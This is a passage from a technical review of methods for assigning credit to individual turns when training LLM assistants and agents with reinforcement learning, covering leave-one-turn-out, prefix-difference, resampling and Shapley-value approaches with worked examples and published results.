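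To address this problem, Tao and colleagues gave each turn a weighted average of its own credit and those of the next two turns, with weights of 1, 0.8 and 0.64. On the cancellation dialogue this would give about 2.0, 3.3 and 0. The number of turns to look ahead matters a good deal. The 4-billion-parameter model scored 30.0 without any of these turn credits, 34.7 and 35.6 with moderate look-ahead, and 28.9 with the longest look-ahead tested, as one would expect if distant turns mostly add noise. Across four benchmarks, the full method raised the average from GRPO's 29.5 to 34.0 for this model, and from 32.5 to 38.1 for one with 30 billion parameters. These comparisons used the same data and tools, but the ablations were single training runs, so differences of about a point mean little.

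Zhao, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Retrieval, Reward, and Training Protocols*, independently tested IGPO against two other methods of per-turn credit and plain training on the final answer, using the same code and the same 9,000 questions. Across five combinations of model and tool-call format, training on the final answer alone had the highest average accuracy in three, and the other two per-turn methods each had the highest in one. IGPO came close in its best case, with 49.1% against 49.5%. In its worst, it reached 29.7% against 45.5%, and the trained agent made only one search per question. The model in that case had received no instruction training, and Zhao and colleagues suggest that the probability it assigned to the right answer, which IGPO uses to compute each turn's credit, was too noisy to guide learning.

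### LOTAPO

Zhu, Wu and Wang (2026), in *LOTAPO*, published in July 2026, replaced the prefix difference with a leave-one-turn-out credit and kept the rest of the setting much the same. LOTAPO waits until the agent has finished searching, then scores the right answer against the whole search history. It leaves out the agent's own final answer, which would otherwise give the result away. For each search turn, it replaces the query, the reasoning before it and the search results with a fixed placeholder, the word "DELETE" in brackets, and scores the right answer again. The turn's raw credit is the fall in the answer's mean log-likelihood, as computed by the model in training:

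Δ = score with the full history − score with the turn replaced

One of their examples shows why later turns matter. The question asks for the main character of *Green Eggs and Ham*, and one search returned a passage in which Sam-I-Am keeps urging another character to try the dish. The passage at first made the answer "Sam-I-Am" less probable, so the prefix difference was −1.858. In a later turn, the model worked out that Sam-I-Am and the unnamed character were different people and that Sam-I-Am drives the plot. Once the conversation included that reasoning, removing the passage lowered the answer's likelihood, and the leave-one-turn-out credit was +1.556. Training on prefix differences would have discouraged the search that found the evidence.

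LOTAPO then converts the raw credits into training signals in four steps:

1. It divides each Δ by a typical size, the median of the nonzero credits in the group, ignoring their signs. The group consists of all search turns in the five attempts at the same question.
2. It applies the hyperbolic tangent (tanh), which squeezes every value into the range from −1 to 1, so that one extreme credit can't dominate.
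3. It subtracts the group's average and divides by the standard deviation, as GRPO does with whole conversations.
4. It sets the result to zero unless it has the same sign as the original Δ. The paper's name for this step is sign-consistency gating.

The cancellation dialogue shows the purpose of the gate. Suppose its three turns are the whole group, with raw credits of 2, 0 and 0. The median nonzero credit is 2, so the scaled credits are 1, 0 and 0, and after tanh they are 0.76, 0 and 0. Subtracting the average and dividing by the standard deviation gives +1.41, −0.71 and −0.71. Without the gate, training would discourage the model from giving the correct steps, because their credit of zero is below the group average. With the gate, the credits become 1.41, 0 and 0, so training neither encourages nor discourages the steps.

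The gate also removes positive signals from harmful searches. If every search for a question did harm, the least harmful would otherwise earn a positive signal because it is above average. Every token the model wrote in a search turn then receives the usual GRPO result for the whole attempt plus half the turn's gated credit. Tokens in the final answer receive only the GRPO result.

The experiments used Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, a small open model with 3 billion parameters, and allowed at most three searches per question. Training drew 80,000 questions from four question-answering datasets. The test used those four and three others, and measured exact match, the share of answers identical to a reference answer once case, punctuation and articles are ignored. LOTAPO averaged 0.326 across the seven. The best method trained only on final answers reached 0.263, and IGPO reached 0.273. Zhu, Wu and Wang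 also tested the type of credit and the gate separately:

| Credit | Without the gate | With the gate |
|---|---|---|
| Prefix differences (IGPO) | 0.273 | 0.282 |
| Leave-one-turn-out (LOTAPO) | 0.285 | 0.326 |

Switching from prefix differences to leave-one-turn-out credit added only 0.012 to IGPO's score. Adding the gate, which corrects the normalization rather than computing credit, brought the other 0.041 of LOTAPO's lead over IGPO. But the gate alone added only 0.009 to IGPO, so most of the 0.053 gain came from combining the two changes, as with the web form and its code. Removing the gate from the full method lowers the score by 0.041, and going back to prefix differences lowers it by 0.044, so leave-one-out credits for the two components would sum to 0.085, well over the actual gain.

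These differences are not firmly established, because each variant has a single figure with no spread across repeated runs, and a gain of 0.01 could easily be chance. Results also vary by dataset. On Bamboogle, leave-one-turn-out credit without the gate did worse than IGPO (0.200 against 0.252), and on HotpotQA it did slightly better without the gate than with it.

The search corpus is another reason for caution. LOTAPO's agents searched a collection built from the 2018 English Wikipedia, which is standard in this research. Zhao and colleagues found that the standard collection lacks the supporting evidence for 3,321 of their 9,000 training questions. Adding the missing documents raised accuracy by 2 to 6 percentage points, more than the differences between training methods. Methods that differed clearly with those documents scored nearly the same without them, and their ranking changed.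 LOTAPO's lead over IGPO is about 5 points and might hold on a complete corpus, but nobody appears to have checked.

LOTAPO also inherits the weaknesses of its credit rule. If two searches return the same passage, removing either one changes the score little, so both get about zero credit. Zhu, Wu and Wang acknowledge that the method doesn't model interactions between turns. A similar problem arises because the model often repeats a fact in a later turn before deciding what to search for next. LOTAPO leaves that restatement in place when it removes the original search, so the fact stays in the transcript and the search that found it may get almost no credit. Zhu, Wu and Wang also say they did not test how much the placeholder itself affects the score.

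### A known answer in place of a user's rating

All three methods measure the likelihood of a known answer, which works for factual questions and has two advantages over a judge. The likelihood comes from the model's own probabilities, so it is the same on every run and reflects very small changes. A judge who grades out of 10 may give the same 8 to two transcripts that differ in quality, and may grade the same transcript differently on another day. Many leave-one-turn-out credits from such a judge would be zero or mostly noise.

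But a conversation with a customer seldom has one right answer whose probability a developer could look up. The user may have wanted the cancellation steps, a refund or some sympathy, and a good final message could be written in thousands of ways. Tao and colleagues consider it unclear whether the likelihood of a reference output would reliably measure progress when the right output is long, such as a change to several files of code, or when the user's preferences are loosely specified. LOTAPO's results therefore show that leave-one-turn-out credit can help when the score is precise and takes little compute, but they don't show whether it would help when the score is a judge's estimate of a user's rating.

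One way round this is to look at the assistant's next action. *InfoPO* (2026) trains agents that interact with users and credits a turn for the information it draws out. It masks the feedback that followed the turn and compares the agent's behaviour with and without it. On average, this credit equals the conditional mutual information between the feedback and the agent's next action, which measures how much the feedback helps predict that action. In the cancellation dialogue, masking "The annual one" would make the agent much less likely to give the steps for an annual plan, so the question would get substantial credit straight away, whereas a prefix difference would give it none. Computing this credit doesn't require a known answer.

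This method can credit a turn for changing the assistant's behaviour without improving it. For example, a question whose answer misled the assistant would earn credit because it changed the next reply. *InfoPO* therefore combines the credit with the outcome of the task, and raises the weight on the information credit when the outcomes in a group vary too little to learn from.

### A leave-one-out credit under the Shapley name

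Some work uses leave-one-out differences but describes them as Shapley values. SHARP, the method in *Who Deserves the Reward?* (2026), trains systems in which several copies of a model work together. A planner splits a question into subtasks, and worker agents carry them out with search and other tools. The paper gives the full Shapley formula but notes that computing it for all agents is intractable. It then credits each worker with a single difference:

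credit of worker m = accuracy of the full run − accuracy with worker m masked out

This is the leave-one-turn-out rule with agents in place of turns. The difference is the term in the Shapley formula where all the other agents are present, but with n agents that term has a weight of only 1/n. The paper describes the difference as an approximation, which would be exact if no worker's contribution depended on the others. Workers who research parts of the same question usually depend on one another, though.

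Accuracy in SHARP is 1 if the final answer is right and 0 if it is wrong, so a worker's credit can only be 1, 0 or −1. If two workers find the same essential fact, both get 0. If three workers each supply one necessary fact, each gets 1, so their credits sum to 3 even though the total gain is at most 1. Removing the planner would leave no run to score, so its credit is instead the average of its workers' positive credits multiplied by a constant.

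These limits affect how the paper's results can be interpreted. After training, 12.96% of worker calls had positive credit and 4.40% had negative credit, which leaves more than 80% at zero. *Who Deserves the Reward?* suggests that much of this tool use could be redundant or neutral. That may be right, but a call can get zero credit because the worker did nothing useful, because another worker found the same thing, or because the run failed for an unrelated reason. No worker in a failed run can earn positive credit, however good its work was.

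The credits helped in training. SHARP averaged 32.56 across four benchmarks, against 30.81 for the strongest competing method, which gave every agent the same reward. On a benchmark of questions that require several linked facts, accuracy was 47.00 without these credits, 47.60 with credit for the planner only, 48.00 with credit for the workers only, and 50.76 with both. These results are evidence that a rough leave-one-out signal can improve on a shared reward, but they are little evidence about Shapley values, which the experiments never computed.

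## Resampling a turn and letting the conversation continue

Removal rules, including LOTAPO's placeholder, leave the later turns as they were, so the scorer reads replies to something that is no longer there. A developer can avoid this by going back to the point just before the turn and letting the conversation happen again. The developer keeps the history up to turn t, has the same model write a new turn t, and runs the conversation to its end with another LLM playing the user. Repeating this several times gives an average final score for the replies the model tends to write at that point. A second batch of continuations keeps the actual turn t. The credit is the difference between the two averages:

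credit of turn t = E[ R | h, a ] − E[ R | h ]

Here h is the conversation before turn t, a is the message the assistant sent, R is the final score, and E is the average over everything that could happen afterwards. In the second term the model also writes turn t afresh, so the term is an average over the model's own alternatives:

E[ R | h ] = Σ π(a′ | h) · E[ R | h, a′ ]

The sum runs over possible messages a′, and π(a′ | h) is the probability that the model writes a′ after h. In reinforcement learning, the first term is written Q(h, a) and the second V(h), so this credit is the advantage described earlier. The standard training update multiplies the adjustment for each action by that action's advantage, so a developer can use this credit directly in training.

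The scorer now reads only complete conversations that the model and the simulated user could have produced, so there is no gap to penalize. The simulated user can also react to the new turn. For example, if a new version of turn 2 is confusing, the user can ask what it means, and the final score reflects the extra exchange.

### The credit for giving the steps

In turn 2 of the cancellation dialogue, the assistant gives the steps for an annual plan. The history is the user's request, the assistant's question and the user's reply, "The annual one". Suppose four continuations after the actual turn score 8, 8, 7 and 9, which average 8. Four continuations in which the model writes turn 2 again score 8, 6, 8 and 7, which average 7.25. Turn 2's credit is the difference, 0.75.

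Scores vary even when turn 2 stays the same, because the user and the assistant phrase the rest of the conversation differently each time. If the standard deviation of a single run is 1, an average of four runs has a standard error of 0.5, and the difference between two such averages has a standard error of √(0.5² + 0.5²), or about 0.7. The credit is about as large as this standard error, so another eight runs could easily give 0 or 1.5. With 15 runs on each side, the standard error would fall to about 0.37, half the credit.

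### Why a routine reply earns little

If the cancellation dialogue stops after turn 2, removing the steps lowers the score by 6 points, so turn 2 gets a credit of 6 under removal and about 0.75 under resampling. The credits differ because removal measures the effect of having the steps at all, while resampling compares them with what the model would usually have written, which is mostly the same steps.

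Suppose conversations end at 8 when the model gives the right steps and at 2 when it doesn't, and it gives them with probability p. The right reply then earns

8 − [ 8p + 2(1 − p) ] = 6(1 − p)

The good reply earns 5.4 points if the model gets it right one time in ten, and 0.3 if it gets it right 19 times in 20. As training makes the good reply more common, its credit shrinks towards zero. The wrong reply earns −6p, so a model that makes the same mistake every time gets a credit of zero for it, because none of its own alternatives is any better. Removing the turn or comparing it with a stronger model's replies could expose that mistake, but resampling from the same model cannot.

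In *Thought Anchors*, Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025) studied which sentences matter in the reasoning that a 14-billion-parameter model writes before answering a maths problem. For each sentence, they ran 100 continuations with it in place and 100 in which the model wrote a new sentence at that point, then measured how far the distribution of final answers shifted. Many of the new sentences meant the same as the original. To deal with routine text, they discarded these and compared the original only with sentences of different meaning.

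The effect of this filter on a dialogue credit is easy to work out. Let q be the probability that a resampled reply means the same as the actual one. Then

unfiltered credit = (1 − q) × filtered credit

With q at 0.95, the steps get a credit of 0.3 without the filter and 6 with it. Removal also gives 6, but it leaves an incoherent transcript. The filtered credit is suited to measuring how much the steps mattered to the user. For training, the unfiltered credit is the advantage, and the filter would exaggerate how much there is left to learn. The filter also wastes most of the runs when q is high, since only one draw in 20 is usable at 0.95.

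Bogdan and colleagues used ten problems that the model solved between 25% and 75% of the time. For each problem they took one correct and one incorrect attempt, and the attempts averaged 144 sentences. Sentences that set out a plan or reconsidered an earlier step affected the final answer more than sentences that recalled facts or did calculations. An older method, which interrupts the model after each sentence and makes it answer at once, rated the calculations as more important. Like the prefix differences that gave the clarifying question a credit of 0, this method scores an unfinished text, so it undervalues sentences that only help later.

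Twenty attempts by one model is a small sample, and the measure shows only that the answers shifted, not whether they improved. The experiment also involved no conversation, since the model wrote every sentence itself.

### COMA and the problem of the default action

Comparing an action with the agent's own alternatives predates chat assistants. In *Counterfactual Multi-Agent Policy Gradients*, Foerster, Farquhar and colleagues (2017) trained teams of units in the strategy game StarCraft, where all the units share one reward. Earlier researchers had credited a unit by replacing its action with a default action and measuring the change in reward. This is leave-one-out with a placeholder, and it has the same weakness. Foerster and colleagues point out that it is generally unclear what the default should be.

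Their method, COMA, needs no default. It averages over everything the unit could have done, weighted by the probability of each action, while the other units' actions stay fixed:

A = Q(s, u) − Σ π(u′) · Q(s, u with u′ in place of this unit's action)

Here s is the state of the game and u is the combined action of all the units. Foerster and colleagues call the second term a counterfactual baseline and note that an earlier quantity, the aristocrat utility, has the same form. They report that COMA significantly improved average performance over comparable methods.

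COMA uses a neural network called a critic to predict the value of alternative actions instead of playing them out. The critic can score every action in one pass because a StarCraft unit chooses from a short list, whereas an assistant has so many possible replies that a developer can only sample a few. COMA can also reasonably hold the other units' actions fixed, because all the units act at the same moment. In a conversation, later turns respond to earlier ones, so a developer who resamples turn 2 must also resample turn 3.

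### Measuring the value instead of predicting it

The best-known use of resampling in LLM training is again in mathematics. PPO, a widely used training algorithm, trains a critic to predict the final score from any point in an answer, and calculates credit from those predictions. *VinePPO* (Kazemnejad, Aghajohari and colleagues, 2024) replaces the critic's predictions with results from sampled continuations. It cuts each answer into steps, samples nine continuations of the partial answer up to each step, and measures the share that reach the right result. A step's credit is the share after it minus the share before it.

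This is a prefix difference that scores a prefix by the average result of finishing it, rather than by grading the unfinished text. A preparatory turn can therefore earn credit straight away. Suppose the assistant opens the cancellation dialogue with the question half the time and with the steps the other half. Conversations average 8 after the question and 6 after the steps, so the average from the start is 7. The question therefore earns +1, whereas the plain prefix difference gave it 0.

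One of the paper's examples asks for the vertex of a parabola, and the answer has eight steps. The two steps that complete the square get credits of 0.2 and 0.5. The step before them, which only rewrites the equation, gets 0. The five steps after them also get 0 because by then the model nearly always finishes correctly. In another example, the model misreads which quantity it needs to find, and that step gets −0.6. In a third, two ordinary lines of a fraction problem get −0.3 and +0.4, although Kazemnejad and colleagues consider neither line insightful or meaningfully wrong. With nine continuations at each point, the standard error of a credit can reach 0.24, so credits like these can be due to chance.

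Even so, the measured values were much more accurate than the critic's. Kazemnejad and colleagues estimated the true value at each step from 256 continuations. Estimates from nine continuations came within 0.05 of that value 70–90% of the time, while the critic started lower and improved only to 65%. For most of training, the critic did little better than chance at picking the best of five possible next steps.

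The better estimates also paid for themselves in training time:

| Model | Seconds per training step, PPO | Seconds per training step, VinePPO | Total time to reach PPO's best accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 billion parameters | 80 | 380 | VinePPO about 3 times faster |
| 7 billion parameters | 312 | 583 | VinePPO about 1.5 times faster |

VinePPO had the highest test accuracy for both models on both sets of maths problems. The two methods differed only in how they estimated value, so this is good evidence that more accurate credit improves training. It is weaker evidence about dialogue, because in a maths answer the model writes every word after the branching point and a program checks the result. No simulated user or judge is involved that could add errors.

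In a maths answer, the credits satisfy efficiency, meaning they sum to the final score minus the model's average score on that problem. In a conversation they don't, because the user's messages also change the expected score and no assistant turn gets credit for those changes. If the user had answered the question with "I don't know", the expected score might have dropped from 8 to 7, but the question's credit would have stayed the same, because it already averages over the answers the user might give. This seems right for training, since the assistant chose the question but had no control over the answer.

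### Resampling messages in teams of agents

In *The Trace Is the State*, Chen, Sun and colleagues (2026) applied resampling to teams of LLM agents that communicate in text. Their method, C3, is closer to dialogue than VinePPO because it assigns credit to a whole message that another agent then reads. In the simplest team, one agent writes a plan for a maths problem and another writes the solution. C3 returns to a message, samples several alternatives from the same agent, and runs the rest of the team to the end after each. A message's credit is its average score minus the average score of the other alternatives. If the second average included the message itself, a good message would raise its own baseline.

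Chen and colleagues tested the credits against separate reference estimates made with 16 continuations per message. Credits from four continuations had a rank correlation of 0.69 with the reference, where 1 means the same order. Two sets of reference estimates had a correlation of 0.73 with each other, so there was little room for improvement. A critic trained on the same runs reached 0.29. When used for training, C3 beat the stronger of two competing methods by 8.28 percentage points on a maths test, averaged over five training runs.

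They also derived how noisy such credits are. With n alternatives, c continuations of each, and a variance of σ² per run,

variance of one credit = (σ² / c) × n / (n − 1)

For two alternatives with four continuations each and a standard deviation of 1, the standard error is again about 0.7. With four alternatives it is 0.58. The observed variance was 0.90 to 1.07 times the predicted variance in teams that exchanged 2 to 10 messages, so the length of the exchange doesn't by itself make a credit noisier. The noise depends on how many runs each message gets and how much the outcomes vary. Outcomes probably vary more in an open-ended conversation with a user than in a maths problem with one right answer, though nobody appears to have measured this.

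The paper proves that replacing an agent's message with a null message, such as a blank, shifts the expected score by an amount that further runs cannot reduce, because the downstream agents then read something they would almost never have received. The shift is the same for every alternative message at that point in the conversation, so it does not change their ranking, but it differs from one point to another. Credits for turn 1 and turn 2 may therefore not be comparable, which is a serious problem for a method meant to divide one score among the turns. Resampling avoids the shift because every message the later agents read comes from the same model.

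Zhang lists several methods from 2026 that adapt resampling to agents acting in an environment. Among them, CRAFT compares continuations that branch from the same point, and AT²PO calculates turn credits from a tree of alternative actions. Repeating real tool calls may be too expensive, so AgentPRM trains a critic for agent tasks and reports eight times better sample efficiency than with labels from repeated continuations.

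### Who plays the user

The nearest work on conversations with a user is *Preference Tree Optimization* (2026). At each assistant turn, its algorithm generates N candidate replies, continues each for up to K steps with a model playing the user, and has an evaluator score the branches. It uses the scores to build a training dataset of preferred and rejected replies. The same branches could be used to calculate a credit for each turn, but the algorithm doesn't do this. Because the continuations stop after at most K steps, a reply would get no credit for benefits that appear later. No published experiment appears to credit the turns of finished user conversations by resampling and compare the results with those from removing turns.

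Such an experiment would depend heavily on the simulated user, who writes half of the conversation after the branching point. *Controllable User Simulation* (2026) found that simulators trained in a standard way stated all their requirements in the first message, whereas people revealed theirs gradually. Their conversations were also longer than real ones. *TurnFlow* (2026) reports that an LLM playing the user without much structure could drift away from its scenario or reveal facts at the wrong moment.

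Either fault would distort the credit for turn 1. Suppose real users name their plan only when asked, and conversations score 8 if the assistant asks and 6 if it doesn't. If the assistant asks half the time, the average score is 7, so asking gets 1 point of credit. But if the simulated user volunteers "I'm on the annual plan" in its next message without being asked, every conversation scores near 8 and asking gets almost no credit. Training on those credits would teach the assistant not to bother asking. The size of this effect on real credits is unknown, though the model trained on emotional conversations did score lower when a different LLM played the user.

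*TurnFlow* reduces the problem by splitting the simulator in two. Fixed rules decide what the user does next, such as accepting a suggestion or withholding a fact, and an LLM only phrases the message. Replies that have the same effect on the user's situation then lead to the same action, which should also make credits less noisy. However, the simulated user can react only in ways the rules allow.

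A recorded conversation with a real person raises a further difficulty, because the simulator has to take over from someone whose account details and patience are mostly missing from the transcript. If the assistant asks in the resampled turn 2 when the user signed up, the simulator must invent a date. Chen and colleagues' credit is guaranteed to be unbiased only if the record contains everything that affects the continuation, or if the developer can redraw the missing parts from the right distribution. Their agents met this condition by design because they read only recorded text. A conversation that began with a simulated user can meet it too, if the developer saves the simulator's scenario and memory. *Efficient Agent Evaluation via Diversity-Guided User Simulation* (2026) describes software that saves the history, the tools' state and the simulator's context before each user message.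 The software varies the user's message to find failures, but a developer could use the same saved states to vary the assistant's.

Restarting from saved text may not restore the model's exact state. *Re-feeding Is Not Replaying* (2026) points out that giving a model the text again is different from resuming the computation that produced it, and that earlier studies, including VinePPO, report no test of how much this matters. A developer can measure the difference by repeating branches that should be identical. It probably matters less when crediting whole turns than single tokens, because continuations of a conversation already vary far more than the difference caused by re-feeding the text.

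### Mistakes that later turns repair

Letting the conversation continue also gives the assistant a chance to recover, which can hide the turn that went wrong. Suppose the assistant mistakenly gives the steps for a monthly plan in turn 2. The simulated user reports that the button isn't there, the assistant apologizes and gives the right steps, and the judge awards 7. If this happens every time, the mistake's credit is 7 − 7.25 = −0.25, which is well within the noise. The correction also gets almost no credit, because the model nearly always makes it once the user has complained.

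In one sense this is accurate, because a mistake that is always repaired does the user little harm. But the result depends on the user staying. If a third of real users gave up at the missing button and those conversations scored 2, the average after the mistake would be about 5.3, and the mistake's credit would be close to −2. Simulated users who never lose patience therefore make errors look less harmful than they are, and the judge may add to this by ignoring how long the conversation took.

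The reasoning experiments show the same pattern when recovery is uncertain. One of Bogdan and colleagues' problems asks how many binary digits the hexadecimal number 66666 has. The answer is 19, but the model's early sentences lead towards 20, and the measured chance of a correct answer falls steadily from sentence 6 to sentence 12. In sentence 13 the model switches to converting the number to decimal first, and the chance rises sharply. Resampling could detect the early error only because the model often failed to recover from it. If the model had always switched to the conversion, resampling would have assigned no blame to sentences 6 to 12 and no credit to sentence 13. Bogdan and colleagues say that they didn't formally examine error correction, and that their analysis doesn't fully handle outcomes that several different routes would have produced.

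Credits also go out of date, because the model's ability to recover from mistakes changes during training. Chen and colleagues make a new copy of the model at each round and use it to compute every credit. The same mistake in turn 2 could therefore lose 2 points early in training and almost none later, even if the user reacted to it in the same way.

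## Averaging over subsets of turns with the Shapley value

Leave-one-turn-out credit and prefix differences each measure a turn against a single set of other turns. The Shapley value, which the mathematician Lloyd Shapley proposed in 1953, measures it against every possible set of other turns and averages the results. Imagine building the conversation by adding the assistant's turns one at a time in a random order. A turn's credit is the rise in the score when it joins, averaged over all the orders:

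credit of turn i = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

The sum runs over every set S of turns that leaves out turn i, n is the number of assistant turns, and |S| is the number of turns in S. The fraction is the share of orders in which exactly the turns in S join before turn i. With three turns, it is 1/3 when S is empty, 1/6 when S holds one turn, and 1/3 when S holds both of the others. These orders are used only in the calculation, so if turn 3 joins before turn 1, the transcript still shows turn 1 first.

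### The credits of the cancellation dialogue

Three turns can be added in six orders. The table shows how much the judge's score rises as each turn is added, using the eight scores given earlier.

| Order of joining | Turn 1 (question) | Turn 2 (steps) | Turn 3 (steps repeated) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3 | 0 | 6 | 0 |
| 1, 3, 2 | 0 | 0 | 6 |
| 2, 1, 3 | 2 | 4 | 0 |
| 2, 3, 1 | 2 | 4 | 0 |
| 3, 1, 2 | 2 | 0 | 4 |
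| 3, 2, 1 | 2 | 0 | 4 |
| **Average** | **4/3** | **7/3** | **7/3** |

The formula gives the same result without listing the orders. Turn 1's credit is 1/3 × 0 + 1/6 × 2 + 1/6 × 2 + 1/3 × 2 = 4/3. The three credits sum to 6, the total gain from the assistant's turns.

The Shapley value avoids the worst errors of both simpler rules. Here it is beside them for the four conversations compared earlier:

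| Conversation | Leave-one-turn-out | Prefix differences | Shapley values |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question, steps, steps repeated | 2, 0, 0 | 0, 6, 0 | 4/3, 7/3, 7/3 |
| Question, steps | 2, 6 | 0, 6 | 1, 5 |
| Steps given twice, no question | 0, 0 | 4, 0 | 2, 2 |
| Form address, then code | 6, 6 | 0, 6 | 3, 3 |

The question now receives some credit, because in four of the six orders the steps are already present when it is added. The steps also receive credit, even though removing either copy alone would lose nothing. But the assistant's pointless repetition receives as much credit as the original answer, and it reduces the credit for turn 2 from 5, which the steps would have received if the conversation had stopped there, to 7/3.

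### What the four axioms promise

Researchers usually justify the Shapley value by its axioms, conditions that a fair division should meet. In *Asymmetric Shapley values*, a paper on explaining the predictions of AI models, Frye, Rowat and Feige (2019) list four axioms and note that no other rule satisfies them all.

Efficiency requires the credits to sum to v(all turns) − v(no turns), which is 6 here. Prefix differences meet this requirement even though they give the question no credit, while leave-one-turn-out credit does not meet it.

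Papers on training often leave v(no turns) out of the condition. Cao and colleagues, for example, define the value of the empty set as 0, so that the credits sum to the full reward. But reward models have no natural zero, and this definition changes the credits. In the cancellation dialogue, it would replace a score of 2 with 0. Whichever turn joined first would then add 2 more points, so each turn would gain 2/3 on average, and the credits would become 2, 3 and 3. A pleasantry that never changed the judge's score would also earn credit, half a point if it were a fourth turn.

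The symmetry axiom requires equal credit for two turns that raise the score by the same amount whichever other turns are present. Turns 2 and 3 meet that condition exactly, so the repetition gets as much credit as the first answer, even though it came later. The axiom applies only to turns that are exactly interchangeable. If turn 3 began with "As I said", it would read oddly without turn 2, the scores would differ slightly, and the axiom would no longer apply.

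Under the null player axiom, a turn that never changes the score, whichever other turns are present, must earn zero. This guarantees much less than it seems to. In a conversation with ten assistant turns, the axiom covers a filler message only if adding it leaves the score unchanged for all 512 subsets of the other nine, which won't happen if the judge's grades vary from run to run. A turn can also earn zero while affecting the score, for example by adding 2 points in half the orders and removing 2 in the other half.

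A repeated answer isn't a null player. *Who Gets the Reward & Who Gets the Blame?* (Yang, Mallick and colleagues, 2025), a conceptual paper with no experiments, proposes Shapley credits for teams of LLM agents and argues that an agent that duplicates another's work will earn close to nothing. This conflicts with the symmetry axiom the paper relies on, because two agents who do identical work must earn the same, and both can't earn nothing if the work mattered. The credit gets close to nothing only when there are many copies. If the assistant gave the steps five times after its question, the question would earn 5/3 and each copy about 0.87.

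The last axiom, additivity, applies when a score is a sum of parts. If a judge grades accuracy and courtesy separately and adds the two marks, each turn's credit for the total equals its credit for accuracy plus its credit for courtesy. A developer can therefore average several runs of a judge before or after calculating credits and get the same result. The axiom does not apply when the scorer combines its marks in some other way. Suppose the developer records only whether the cancellation dialogue scored at least 7. The dialogue then passes only if it contains the question and at least one copy of the steps. Turn 1, the question, completes this pair in four of the six orders and gets a credit of 2/3, while turns 2 and 3 get 1/6 each. The question now has the largest credit instead of the smallest, although the judge's grades have not changed.

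### The removal rule still decides the credits

For each value function v, only one division satisfies the axioms, but the axioms don't determine v. For a conversation, choosing v includes deciding how to remove turns and whether to score the shortened transcript as it stands or a continuation of it.

Suppose the developer lets the assistant and a simulated user continue each shortened conversation to its end, as Feng and colleagues do. In the earlier example, conversations averaged 7 from the start, 8 after the question, and 6 when the assistant gave the steps without asking. So v is 8 for every set that includes turn 1, 6 for the sets that hold only copies of the steps, and 7 for the empty set. The formula now gives

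- turn 1: 1/3 × 1 + 1/6 × 2 + 1/6 × 2 + 1/3 × 2 = 5/3
- turn 2: 1/3 × (−1) + 1/6 × 0 + 1/6 × 0 + 1/3 × 0 = −1/3
- turn 3: the same as turn 2, −1/3

The credits sum to 8 − 7 = 1. Both sets of credits satisfy all four axioms, but the correct steps get the most credit in one and negative credit in the other. Their credit is negative here because the model can supply the steps later anyway, and giving them before asking about the plan does some harm.

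Li, Lee and Bareinboim (2026), in *Counterfactual Shapley Credit Assignment*, found the same sensitivity in a small computer game where an agent has to pick up a key, unlock a door and reach a goal, which takes at least 13 moves. They credited each move in a recorded game by replacing sets of moves with those of a baseline player, and applied the same formula to the same game with two different baselines. When the baseline moved at random, credit was spread almost evenly, because nearly every move had to be right. When the baseline was a navigator that always took the shortest path and ignored walls, the moves after the door received almost no credit, because the navigator would have made them anyway. The credit went to picking up the key, opening the door and the moves towards them.

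A Shapley credit is therefore hard to interpret without knowing the removal rule. Zhang proposes that researchers attach a short card to any credit figure, listing the unit that receives credit, the alternative it was compared with, and a test that could disprove the claim. For dialogue, the description of the alternative would have to include what happened to the user's replies.

### How an incoherent transcript shifts credit

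Suppose turn 2 begins "Since you're on the annual plan". If turn 1 is removed, the user never mentions a plan, and the judge deducts c points for the confusion. Additivity lets a developer compute the credits for this penalty separately and add them to the credits already calculated.

Turn 2 joins before turn 1 in half the orders. In those orders, turn 2 lowers the score by c, and turn 1 then repairs the transcript and raises the score by c. In the other half, the penalty never appears. On average, turn 1 therefore gains c/2 and turn 2 loses c/2. Turn 3 is unaffected.

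The same penalty affects leave-one-turn-out credit differently. The full transcript has no penalty, but deleting turn 1 leaves turn 2 referring to nothing, so turn 1 gains c. Deleting turn 2 causes no confusion, so turn 2 gains nothing.

| Credits | Turn 1 | Turn 2 | Turn 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley values, no penalty | 4/3 | 7/3 | 7/3 |
| Shapley values, c = 2 | 7/3 | 4/3 | 7/3 |
| Leave-one-turn-out, no penalty | 2 | 0 | 0 |
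| Leave-one-turn-out, c = 2 | 4 | 0 | 0 |

The Shapley value halves the error on turn 1 but creates an opposite error on turn 2. With c = 2, the question gets more credit than the answer, and the repetition gets more credit than the message it repeats. The two errors cancel in the total, which is still 6, so checking the total won't reveal them.

In longer conversations, the effect depends on which turns refer to which. Suppose each turn after the first in a ten-turn conversation refers back to the one before it, and each broken reference lowers the score by a point. Each middle turn then gains half a point from the turn after it and loses half a point for its own broken reference, so only the first and last turns get the wrong credit, by +0.5 and −0.5. Leave-one-turn-out credit would give nine of the turns a point too much each. But if all nine later turns refer back to the first, as they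 might when the first establishes who the customer is, the first turn gains 4.5 points and each later turn loses half a point. In practice, early questions probably benefit most.

The Shapley value also relies heavily on transcripts that are mostly missing. Every size of S receives the same total weight, 1/n, so in a ten-turn conversation, half the weight in each turn's credit falls on cases where that turn is added to four or fewer of the other nine. These transcripts have the most gaps. If the developer keeps nine of the ten turns at random, the turn immediately before a kept turn is missing one time in nine. If only two turns remain, it is missing eight times in nine. Leave-one-turn-out credit avoids such transcripts because it removes only one turn at a time.

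SCAR assumes that a reward model can meaningfully score partial text, which Cao and colleagues list as a limitation. They suggest that v(S) would ideally be the expected reward when the kept units stay fixed and the model writes the rest, but for practical reasons they replace the missing units with blank space. *Owen-Shapley Policy Optimization* (Nath, Garakani and colleagues, 2026) makes the stronger claim that standard preference reward models can't score partial completions at all.

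Their own method, OSPO, trains models to write product-search queries. It treats phrases as players and scores a set of phrases by how well a search engine does with them, which works because a fragment such as "blue midi dress" is itself a sensible query. Nath and colleagues consider only sets of consecutive phrases, partly to save computation and partly because skipping the middle of a query leaves fragments that could confuse the scorer.

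Applied to dialogue, that restriction would prevent gaps inside a transcript, but a block made of turns 4 to 6 would still begin in the middle of a conversation. The restriction can also leave out a comparison needed to credit a turn. Suppose three consecutive turns are all indispensable. The middle turn makes a difference only when both of its neighbours are present, but OSPO never scores those two without it because they aren't consecutive. The middle turn therefore gets no credit, and the outer two share all of it. The full Shapley value would credit all three equally.

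### Whether training on the credits changes the best policy

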